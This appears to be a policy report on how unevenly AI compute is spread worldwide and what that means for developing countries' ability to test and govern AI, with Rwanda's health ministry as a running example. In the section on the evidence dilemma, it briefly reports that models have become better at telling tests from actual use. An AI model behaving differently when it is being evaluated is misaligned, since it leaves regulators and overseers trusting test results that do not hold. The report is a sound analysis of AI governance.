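# The global AI compute divide and the capacity of developing countries to govern AI

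## What the AI capability divide is and why it matters for government

The AI capability divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, adapt, test and steer advanced artificial intelligence, not just use it. Much of the discussion is about compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train AI models and that anyone needs to run them. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most other governments must decide what to permit, buy or forbid without being able to build such a model or test one properly. This is hardest for developing economies, meaning those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income.

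Rwanda's health ministry is in roughly this position. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to a pilot. The pilot aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in African countries by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* announcement. More than 50 Rwandan clinics will test the technology. Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 patients, and the recommended number is four, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). The government has also signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic, another American developer, covering the ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality.

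Suppose the ministry must decide whether hospitals may use such a model to advise clinicians. Officials would want to know how often it gives wrong advice in Kinyarwanda, and whether next month's version will behave like this month's. If the model is proprietary, ministry staff can send it questions and read the answers, but they cannot inspect or rebuild it, and they can test it only as far as the developer's terms allow. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates outsiders' control over proprietary models as "none". It also describes machine translation from Tigrinya, a language of 7 to 9 million people, that turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". But refusing permission could also deprive patients of better care. The report cites Kenyan studies in which clinical AI support in English improved outcomes,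 and Rwandan health workers responded well to a similar tool with Kinyarwanda translation.

South Africa's medicines regulator has an easier question to answer. The hospital group Netcare has applied to license an algorithm, developed with a German company, that predicts dangerous deterioration from heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and respiratory rate. Netcare first ran a clinical trial in its own intensive care and high care units, according to ITWeb's *Netcare submits AI clinical algorithm for approval* (2026). A local trial can cover most of what the tool will do because it has one task and a short list of inputs, while no single trial comes close to covering the uses of a general-purpose model that will answer whatever anyone types.

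### Training, running and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how software turns an input into an output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers set these numbers through training. Developers feed examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means passing a user's text through the finished weights to produce an answer one token at a time.

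A country may be able to run a model that it could never train, as some rough arithmetic shows. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶, operations. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure as its threshold for a frontier model (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

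An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during a long training run. At that lower rate, training the model would take one chip nearly 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips working together a little over three months. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. One chip could in principle do that in a few seconds, but the model's weights would not fit in its memory, so a dozen or more chips would have to share them.

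Frontier compute is a concentration of chips large enough to train a leading AI model. Since countries own different mixes of chips, analysts convert each stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same processing power. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers pay this because, for years, larger models trained with more data and compute have performed better. Recently, more of the improvement has come from refining models after the main training run and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. Longer computation also makes models more expensive to run, and therefore to test.

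### Four gaps under one name

"The AI divide" can refer to any of four things, most commonly a gap in use. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A country can still be much further along in use than in the other three. A South African programme that includes AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays has screened more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis from 33 mobile clinics, according to figures Rennie Naidoo cites in allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026).

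Adapting a model means changing it to suit a language, a health system or a body of law. The usual starting point is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Sensitive data can then stay in the country, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. However, the United Nations panel points out that further training can also remove safeguards, and that the developer cannot see or stop misuse.

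*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls and national AI capability, argues that building a frontier model from scratch is neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. Smaller models are more feasible. For example, the South African company Lelapa AI trained and tested its InkubaLM language model on eight Nvidia A100 chips, with free cloud credits from Microsoft.

The remaining capability is judging models, which means finding out what they can do, how they fail and whether their safeguards hold. A structured test of these things is called an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests,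 and to keep doing so over time. Besides compute, evaluators need access to the model, test data, scoring tools and steady funding. A lack of test data alone can prevent evaluation. According to *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026), Latin American institutions cannot evaluate the foreign systems they already use because they lack regional benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

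A country can have one of these abilities without the others. Singapore trains no frontier model, yet its AI safety institute (a public body that tests advanced AI and advises government) led international tests in ten languages and ran them all on its own platform. India funds the development of its own models, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) rightly treats the quality of those models and the maturity of independent testing as separate questions.

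The UN panel instead divides the subject into three capacities. Infrastructure is the material base, including compute inside the country's borders. Talent is the ability to train, attract and keep skilled people. Governance capacity, which the panel groups with public services, is officials' ability to understand AI development well enough to steer, regulate and support it. For the ministry in Kigali, infrastructure and talent matter mainly for what they contribute to governance. A government can own a data centre without employing anyone who can interpret a test result and use it to set a condition of approval.

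### What a government has to decide, and on what evidence

Governance capacity is a state's ability to understand a technology, choose rules for it, enforce them and influence rules made abroad. Choosing rules generally involves choosing a risk framework, a set of rules or methods for deciding which AI risks count, how to measure them and what must be done about them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, which grades risk from minimal to unacceptable, with the African Union's 2024 strategy, which covers environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values. An official who applied the African Union's list to a hospital model would have to consider data centres' water supply and the loss of indigenous knowledge as well as patients. Whether that list is better for Rwandan hospitals depends partly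 on how models fail there.

Developers hold much of the evidence on how models go wrong. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the developer, or sometimes the state that hosts it, knows much more than the party that must make decisions. The UN panel observes that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

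The evidence dilemma would remain even if developers disclosed everything, because capabilities change within months while evidence about harm accumulates slowly. According to Bengio and colleagues, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More testing eases the dilemma but does not remove it, because pre-release results do not reliably predict how a model behaves after release, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from actual use.

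Waiting makes sense when a government expects the value of what it learns to outweigh the harm or lost benefit in the meantime. Waiting is harder to justify for a country that does no testing. According to the UN panel, evidence on AI's impacts comes disproportionately from high-income, English-language settings. A ministry that postpones its decision without running or commissioning a study of Kinyarwanda-speaking patients could know little more in a year than it does today, while the delay would still cause the usual harm or lost benefit.

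A scientific synthesis, in which appointed experts assess published evidence for governments, might supply some of what is missing. The most prominent examples are the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report, but neither can include information that developers have not disclosed.

### From chips to rules

The argument that scarce compute is a problem for government depends on a chain of causes. A country with little compute has worse access to models and develops and keeps fewer experts, so it tests AI systems less. With few test results, its officials are worse at judging competing risk frameworks, which gives the government less influence over the rules that end up applying to it.

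Parts of this argument have serious support. The UN panel warns that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape governance frameworks and emerging standards. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which economic power and power over the rules reinforce each other. In a statement released with the panel's report, António Guterres put the premise more bluntly: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations, 2026). But governments often regulate things they understand poorly, and any step in the chain could fail.

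Factors other than compute may restrict access and expertise. Developers decide who may look inside their models, regardless of what chips the person asking owns. Some useful tests also need little hardware. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of chip time for a study of speech recognition, and a Barcelona-led evaluation of AI on fetal ultrasound scans ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for the ultrasound evaluation, but no African institution designed the study or did the analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites were short of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation rather than hardware.

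Expertise, in turn, may not lead to testing. For a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The published reports credit the lead institute with running those tasks and document no model runs by Kenya. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues instead that tests are generally scarce because nobody with leverage demands them or pays for them. It found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. One was an audit, commissioned by the Inter-American Development Bank, of Robot Laura, a hospital system that predicts clinical deterioration and had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in Brazil by 2021. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published through the foundation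 whose auditors did that work, so they have an interest in funders commissioning more of it. Still, the audit happened because a funder asked for it, and it did not require building a data centre first.

People can also judge a framework without testing anything. Researchers at the Kenyan firm Qhala, for example, used only public documents to criticise HealthBench, a benchmark for medical AI. And even with good test results showing how a model fails, a society still has to decide how much failure to accept.

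*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries in the global South could also gain a role in AI governance by hosting important data centres. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that they were writing rules anyway. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations on providers. Most of this activity has little force so far. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings, so even competent government testing could have no effect.

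Rich countries can have weak testing capacity too. The UN panel judges that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya and Canada were the only members with no documented model runs across the three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes. The records do not show whether either country chose that role. Ten institutes are too few to establish causes, but national income clearly does not separate the members with documented runs from those without.

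Income is also a poor guide to compute. China, long a middle-income country on the World Bank's scale, has about 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, second only to the United States. India is much poorer per head but has approved a national AI programme of roughly $1.25 billion. The Gulf states are exceptions of the opposite kind. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is rich and has produced the Falcon family of open models, but it depends on a chip supply chain that a few foreign firms dominate. The label "Global South" is imprecise too, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard apply it to Singapore. Comparing rich and poor countries is therefore a poor way to learn what compute does for a government. Better comparisons would be between countries with similar incomes but different amounts of compute, or between countries with similar compute, only some of which run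 tests.

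## Where AI compute is and whether the gap is widening

Governments treat compute as a strategic asset but do not systematically track where it is or who can use it, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. Researchers therefore estimate national shares indirectly, from customs records, public announcements of large supercomputers, or the websites of cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The United States is far ahead in the estimates based on customs records and supercomputers, but China was slightly ahead in a 2023 count based on cloud companies' websites.

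### Customs records, supercomputers and cloud regions

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI development, bases these figures on customs records. Chip companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so trade statistics show roughly where the chips go next. Epoch then adds the chips that China makes for itself.

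These are shares of computing power. China's share of chips is higher, at about 18%, so the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

Customs records can mislead when traders hide a shipment or when chips move on after their first stop. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records alone could place about $3 billion of servers in Malaysia that had gone to China. An error of that size would hardly change the American share, but it could greatly inflate a middle-income country's apparent stock of compute.

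Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. That would be about 12% of world capacity, which had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The same rough calculation gives 9% with the low smuggling estimate and 17% with the high one.

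Customs records also don't show who uses a chip after it arrives. For example, Chinese companies rent compute in other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this rented compute because it covers only hardware that physically entered China.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, counted known machines instead. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and other public sources for systems that could train large AI models. By early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance they found, and China had about 15%. They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but believe the distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, are more cautious about Epoch's data on such systems, and treat the Chinese figures as a lower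 bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Pilz and colleagues also left out any system that, when it began operating, had less than 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. A developing country that opened a national centre that month with 1,000 of the same chips would therefore have had a recorded share of zero.

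The two estimates for China, 10% and 15%, are fairly easy to reconcile. The supercomputer figure ends in early 2025 and covers only large, publicly disclosed systems, while the customs figure runs into 2026 and covers chips in systems of any size. According to 何, the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, which would have lowered other countries' cumulative shares. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could also explain the whole difference.

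Counting cloud regions takes less work and is easier to repeat. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area, and customers who rent compute choose which region to use. Cloud companies list the types of chip available in each region on their websites, so anyone can check the results. But the lists do not show how many chips there are. A count of sites would treat Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as equal to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

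### The Oxford census

The main count of cloud regions is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), from a group led by the Oxford Internet Institute. It divides countries into three classes according to the AI chips that cloud companies offer there. The group listed every region that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent operated in October 2023 and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the cloud companies to check the results and look for explanations.

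The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the Nvidia chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the most capable chip on offer:

- **Compute North** countries had the A100, released in 2020, or the newer H100, both suitable for training advanced models. This class contained the United States, China and 15 others.
- **Compute South** countries had only the V100, released in 2017, which is slow for training but adequate for running finished models. There were 13 of them, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
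- **Compute Desert** countries, which means all the rest, had no AI chips in any of the six companies' regions.

The names only loosely match the usual division between Global North and Global South. India, which the World Bank classifies as lower-middle-income, was in the Compute North, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that all lower-middle-income and low-income countries were in the Compute Desert. Taiwan, where companies package nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, was in the Compute South because its one region offered only the V100. Some rich countries, including Norway and the United Arab Emirates, were in the Compute Desert, but they can afford to build their own clusters or rent chips abroad.

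Latin America had six of the 101 AI-equipped regions in the census, according to the paper's country table (the text gives five), and all of them relied on the V100. South Asia had three, all in India, and one of those offered the A100. Africa had one, in South Africa. Africa and South Asia together have more than two-fifths of the world's people but had 4% of the AI-equipped regions.

| | Compute since 2022, from customs and production data | Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | AI-equipped cloud regions, October 2023 |
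|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 75% | 22 of 101 |
| China | 10% | 15% | 27 of 101 |
| All other countries | 18% | 10% | 52 of 101 |
| Latin America | part of the 18% | part of the 10% | 6 of 101 |
| South Asia | part of the 18% | part of the 10% | 3 of 101 |
| Africa | part of the 18% | part of the 10% | 1 of 101 |

The 18% also includes Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, so the three developing regions together must hold considerably less. Africa's share of computing power is probably below the 1% that the cloud census suggests. The cloud companies' staff would not disclose how many chips each cloud region had, but the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more of any given type.

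The Oxford researchers later repeated the census and added three European companies (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They found 225 regions, and the 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* (some accounts give 32). Twenty-four of these countries had hardware suitable for training, and the other nine had only hardware for running models. The United States had 26 AI-equipped regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa was still the only African one.

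The two censuses are not reliable evidence of a trend. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had an AI-equipped region in 2023 and none in the update. Cloud companies may have withdrawn old hardware, or the update may have excluded the V100, which was eight years old by 2025. The EU's count rose from 11 regions to 27 partly because the update added European companies.

### Territory, company and chip maker

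Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped compute because they think states can more easily impose rules on AI systems that developers train or run on their territory. Unlike data and algorithms, a large data centre is visible, consumes megawatts of power and has a fixed location. Every state, however small, has legal authority over its own territory. A government that passes a law covering data centres abroad may struggle to enforce it, and other states may contest it.

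A Compute North government could, for example, require an audit of a developer's algorithm and data before training begins on local chips. A Compute South government could decide which finished models may run in its data centres. The United States needs this method less because it has direct authority over most leading developers, and the European Union can set conditions for access to its large market. Control through compute is most attractive to states with neither advantage, but most of them have little or no compute.

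The argument has a weakness that follows partly from Lehdonvirta and colleagues' own account. They say training chips are concentrated in the United States because developers elsewhere can usually send their training work there with little loss of performance. But then a developer who dislikes one country's audit can also train in another. If a government hosts only a small fraction of the world's training chips, its audit could drive developers away without changing how they build models.

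Rules about running models may have more force. Companies have reasons to run models near their users, because distance delays a model's answers, which matters for uses such as voice assistants, and moving data can be expensive. But many services still work well enough from abroad. Rwanda had no AI-equipped region in either census, so any model its clinics used through one of these cloud companies would have had to run in another country.

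There is also little evidence that hosting compute gives governments power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe no state that has made training conditional on an audit. Their closest example is Norway, which requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Norway was in the Compute Desert, as were Kenya and Nigeria, yet Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding rules for AI providers.

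Besides territory, a government can have power over compute through the company that owns it or the company that makes the chips. South Africa has power only through territory, which lets its government inspect a data centre there and apply local law to it. All nine companies in the later census are American, Chinese or European, so a foreign company operates any AI-equipped region that the census found in South Africa. That company decides which chips to install, how many, and when to replace them. In 2023 it offered only the V100 in South Africa, not the more powerful Nvidia chips in the census. If the operator is American, the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US law enforcement to demand data it holds in South Africa. China's National Intelligence Law may have similar reach over Chinese operators.

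The Oxford researchers define the highest level of "compute sovereignty" as having domestically owned companies operate the data centres on a country's territory. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard. The researchers acknowledge that this result partly reflects their focus on large companies, since smaller local providers may matter in their home markets.

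*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) concludes that neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its operations establishes government control by itself. The report records which parts of the AI supply chain countries occupy, from materials to finished products. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Its government can regulate a foreign-owned factory but cannot decide what the parent company will build next or where.

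Power over chip makers is the hardest kind to obtain. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The United States can use export controls to decide who may buy Nvidia's best chips. In 2023 no cloud region in China offered the H100, or even the two chips Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

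China has data centres on its own territory and domestic companies to run them, but it is still trying to replace foreign chip makers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips. If China finds this difficult, a smaller country that builds a data centre should expect to keep depending on foreign suppliers.

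### Stock, share and ownership

Whether the gap is widening depends on which gap one means. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A country whose stock grows more slowly than that loses share even while it adds chips. If *g* is the factor by which its stock grows each year, *G* is the same factor for the world, and *t* is the number of years, then:

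share(*t*) = share(0) × (*g* / *G*)^*t*

A country that doubles its compute every year still loses share when the world's total grows 3.3-fold a year. If it starts with 0.5% of the world's compute, after three years it has 2³, or eight, times as much, while the world has 3.3³, or about 36, times as much. Its share has fallen to 0.5% × 8/36, or about 0.11%.

Growth in the world's AI computing capacity has recently slowed, which makes it easier for a country to keep its share. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a figure. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), down from about sixfold in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart add that any further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically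 significant and may be a lull between generations of chips. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the imaginary country would have 0.23% of it after three years, so doubling every year would still be too slow to keep its share.

In absolute terms, that country would be better off. With 0.5% of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it would start with about 85,000 and have about 680,000 three years later. The three-month training run described earlier needs about 30,000 H100s, so the country could go from two such runs at a time to more than twenty. It could also test and run many more models, and falling prices and open-weight models would help it further. For a health ministry that wants to check how a model answers in Kinyarwanda, the amount of compute available matters much more than the country's share.

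The share matters more for a country that wants to train a frontier model, because the compute required keeps growing. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate it grows almost 70-fold in three years, while the imaginary country's compute grows eightfold. The country would get much better at its other uses of compute but fall further behind the leading developers.

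Even this comparison may overstate the capacity of countries that keep old chips. H100-equivalents measure chips by their maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns that this does not perfectly reflect real performance. Memory and communication between chips also matter, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. When Epoch took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If a country has many older chips, its share of the capacity to run agents could therefore fall faster than its share of H100-equivalents.

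The best actual figures over time are for the United States, and its share is rising. It received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022. All other countries, including China, received 22%, down from an average of 28%. They are still receiving more in absolute terms. Even if their share had fallen from 28% to 22% in a single year, a 2.5-fold increase in sales would have given them almost twice as much new compute as the year before.

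Some rich countries have lost ground too. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan were traditionally supercomputing powers, but Pilz and colleagues find that they now play only a marginal role in AI supercomputers.

Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ownership can become more concentrated even as compute spreads to more countries. If Microsoft opened a large data centre in Kenya, for example, Kenya's share of compute would rise, and so would the five companies' share. Ownership also differs from use, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

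Governments everywhere have fallen behind companies in AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found that industry's share of the performance of known AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public systems. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance increases about eightfold in six years.

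For most developing countries, the claim that the gap is widening is inferred from these totals. The cloud censuses differ too much to show a trend, and a falling share for everyone outside the United States could hide gains by countries such as India or Brazil. Epoch's customs database is the most promising source for yearly national figures, but a small country's figures could be badly wrong if chips pass through it on their way elsewhere.

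Whether the concentration will last depends partly on its cause. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach the United States first and spread later, in which case the gap should narrow. Alternatively, early American demand may have led cloud companies to build their largest clusters there, and expanding a few big sites is cheaper than building many small ones. There is some evidence for both explanations. The Oxford researchers counted 17 countries with training hardware in 2023 and 24 in the update, although they had added companies to the count. But the American share of new compute has risen, which is hard to explain as a delay in delivery. More countries now seem to have some chips that can train a model, but the amounts needed to train a leading one are still accumulating mainly in the United States.

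## What a country can do with rented compute and foreign models

A government that owns no AI chips can rent them by the hour, pay to use a foreign company's model over the internet, or download an open-weight model. A few organisations can also apply to use models that developers keep from the public. Counting the chips inside a country can therefore badly understate what its officials can do. But each route gives them different access to the model, and most routes depend on someone else's continued permission.

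### Renting chips abroad

A government that rents chips in a foreign data centre decides what to run on them, so it can build a model, or adapt and test an open one. A health ministry, for example, could train an open-weight model further on medical text in Kinyarwanda, repeat the same test a hundred times and keep every result. It could not load or look inside the proprietary models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, because the developers keep the weights.

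Rents vary by contract, but the largest deals give a rough idea of the price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while the compute it used grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is a little under $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100-equivalents in xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is at most about $6 an hour for each.

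The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier takes about 70 million chip-hours, so renting the chips at $2 to $6 an hour each would cost $140 million to $420 million. Running a trillion-parameter open model on 16 chips for a week would cost about $5,000 to $16,000, and the 20 hours of chip time in Sunbird AI's speech study would cost $40 to $120. A small customer without a long contract may pay more. Even so, many ministries could afford to rent chips for testing, though very few could do so for frontier training.

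The price of renting compute can also rise. Epoch AI estimates that it had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and thinks the most likely cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. A ministry in Kigali that rents compute has to compete with these companies for it.

Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) found that Google lists no African location for its own AI chips, called TPUs, and that Amazon keeps its largest groups of AI chips outside most of the continent. African customers who use these chips face the delays and data-transfer charges mentioned earlier. They must also follow laws on exporting personal data, such as South Africa's, which requires safeguards for these transfers.

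The cloud company can end the rental, and its home government may be able to make it do so.

### Using a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model runs it in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and users send text to it over the internet. Users need no AI chips and usually pay by the token, so a rural clinic can use a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A ministry can give the model standing instructions and national treatment guidelines, but it cannot examine the calculations behind an answer, and its test results may stop being valid when the developer replaces the version the ministry tested.

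A developer or its government can withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's statement (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to ensure compliance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

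A Rwandan hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it that night, regardless of its contract. The order covered only two models, so a hospital using an older Anthropic model would have been unaffected. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public, so the interruption was temporary, but a hospital that had built its triage around Fable 5 could not have known in June that it would be.

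### Downloading the weights

Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, nobody else can switch it off. Officials can keep the same version for years, so this year's test results will still apply to the model that clinics use next year. They can also run it without an internet connection, study its internal calculations and retrain it. They usually cannot see the training data, so it is hard to tell whether it included the test questions.

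The cost depends mainly on the model's size. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of fourteen H100s. If a ministry has to rent those chips abroad, a foreign company can still cut it off. Smaller models avoid this problem but perform somewhat less well. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

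Larger open models have become good enough for much commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that account for Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But users depend on developers to keep publishing weights. If developers stop, users still have a working model, but it becomes increasingly outdated.

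### Falling prices and a lasting lag

Most government tasks do not need the best model. If a model from early 2025 can summarise patient records well enough, a health ministry only needs to know what that level of performance costs today. The gap between countries is much smaller when measured by this cost than by chip counts.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. A ministry with a million questions of that difficulty would have paid about $300,000 at the first price and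 $400 at the second.

The 13-fold figure is an average, and other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier studies that found price declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The model's price is also only part of the cost of using it. A clinic still has to pay for its internet connection and for the nurse who checks the answer, and those costs don't fall as quickly.

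Open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by months rather than years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

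Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry calculated for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October 2026. A lag on a general index may also be a poor guide to how well open models handle Kinyarwanda.

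A short lag doesn't mean that users of open models are catching up. If the best proprietary models gain *r* points a year on some index, and open models follow *L* years behind, then the distance between them at any moment is:

distance = *r* × *L*

The formula does not include time, so the distance stays constant as long as *r* and *L* do. On Raschka's index, the top proprietary score rose from about 323 to 368 in 177 days, or roughly 90 points a year. With a lag of three months, the distance is about 23 points. The table combines these figures with a task that costs $100,000 today and gets 13 times cheaper each year.

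| Years from now | Cost of the fixed task | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 368 | 345 | 23 |
| 1 | $7,700 | 458 | 435 | 23 |
| 2 | $590 | 548 | 525 | 23 |
| 3 | $46 | 638 | 615 | 23 |

After three years the task costs less than $50, and the open model is far better than anything the public can use today, but it is still exactly as far behind as it was at the start. The actual gap in December was 31 points, which differs from the constant gap in this example because new models arrive in jumps. Prices also fall unevenly. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

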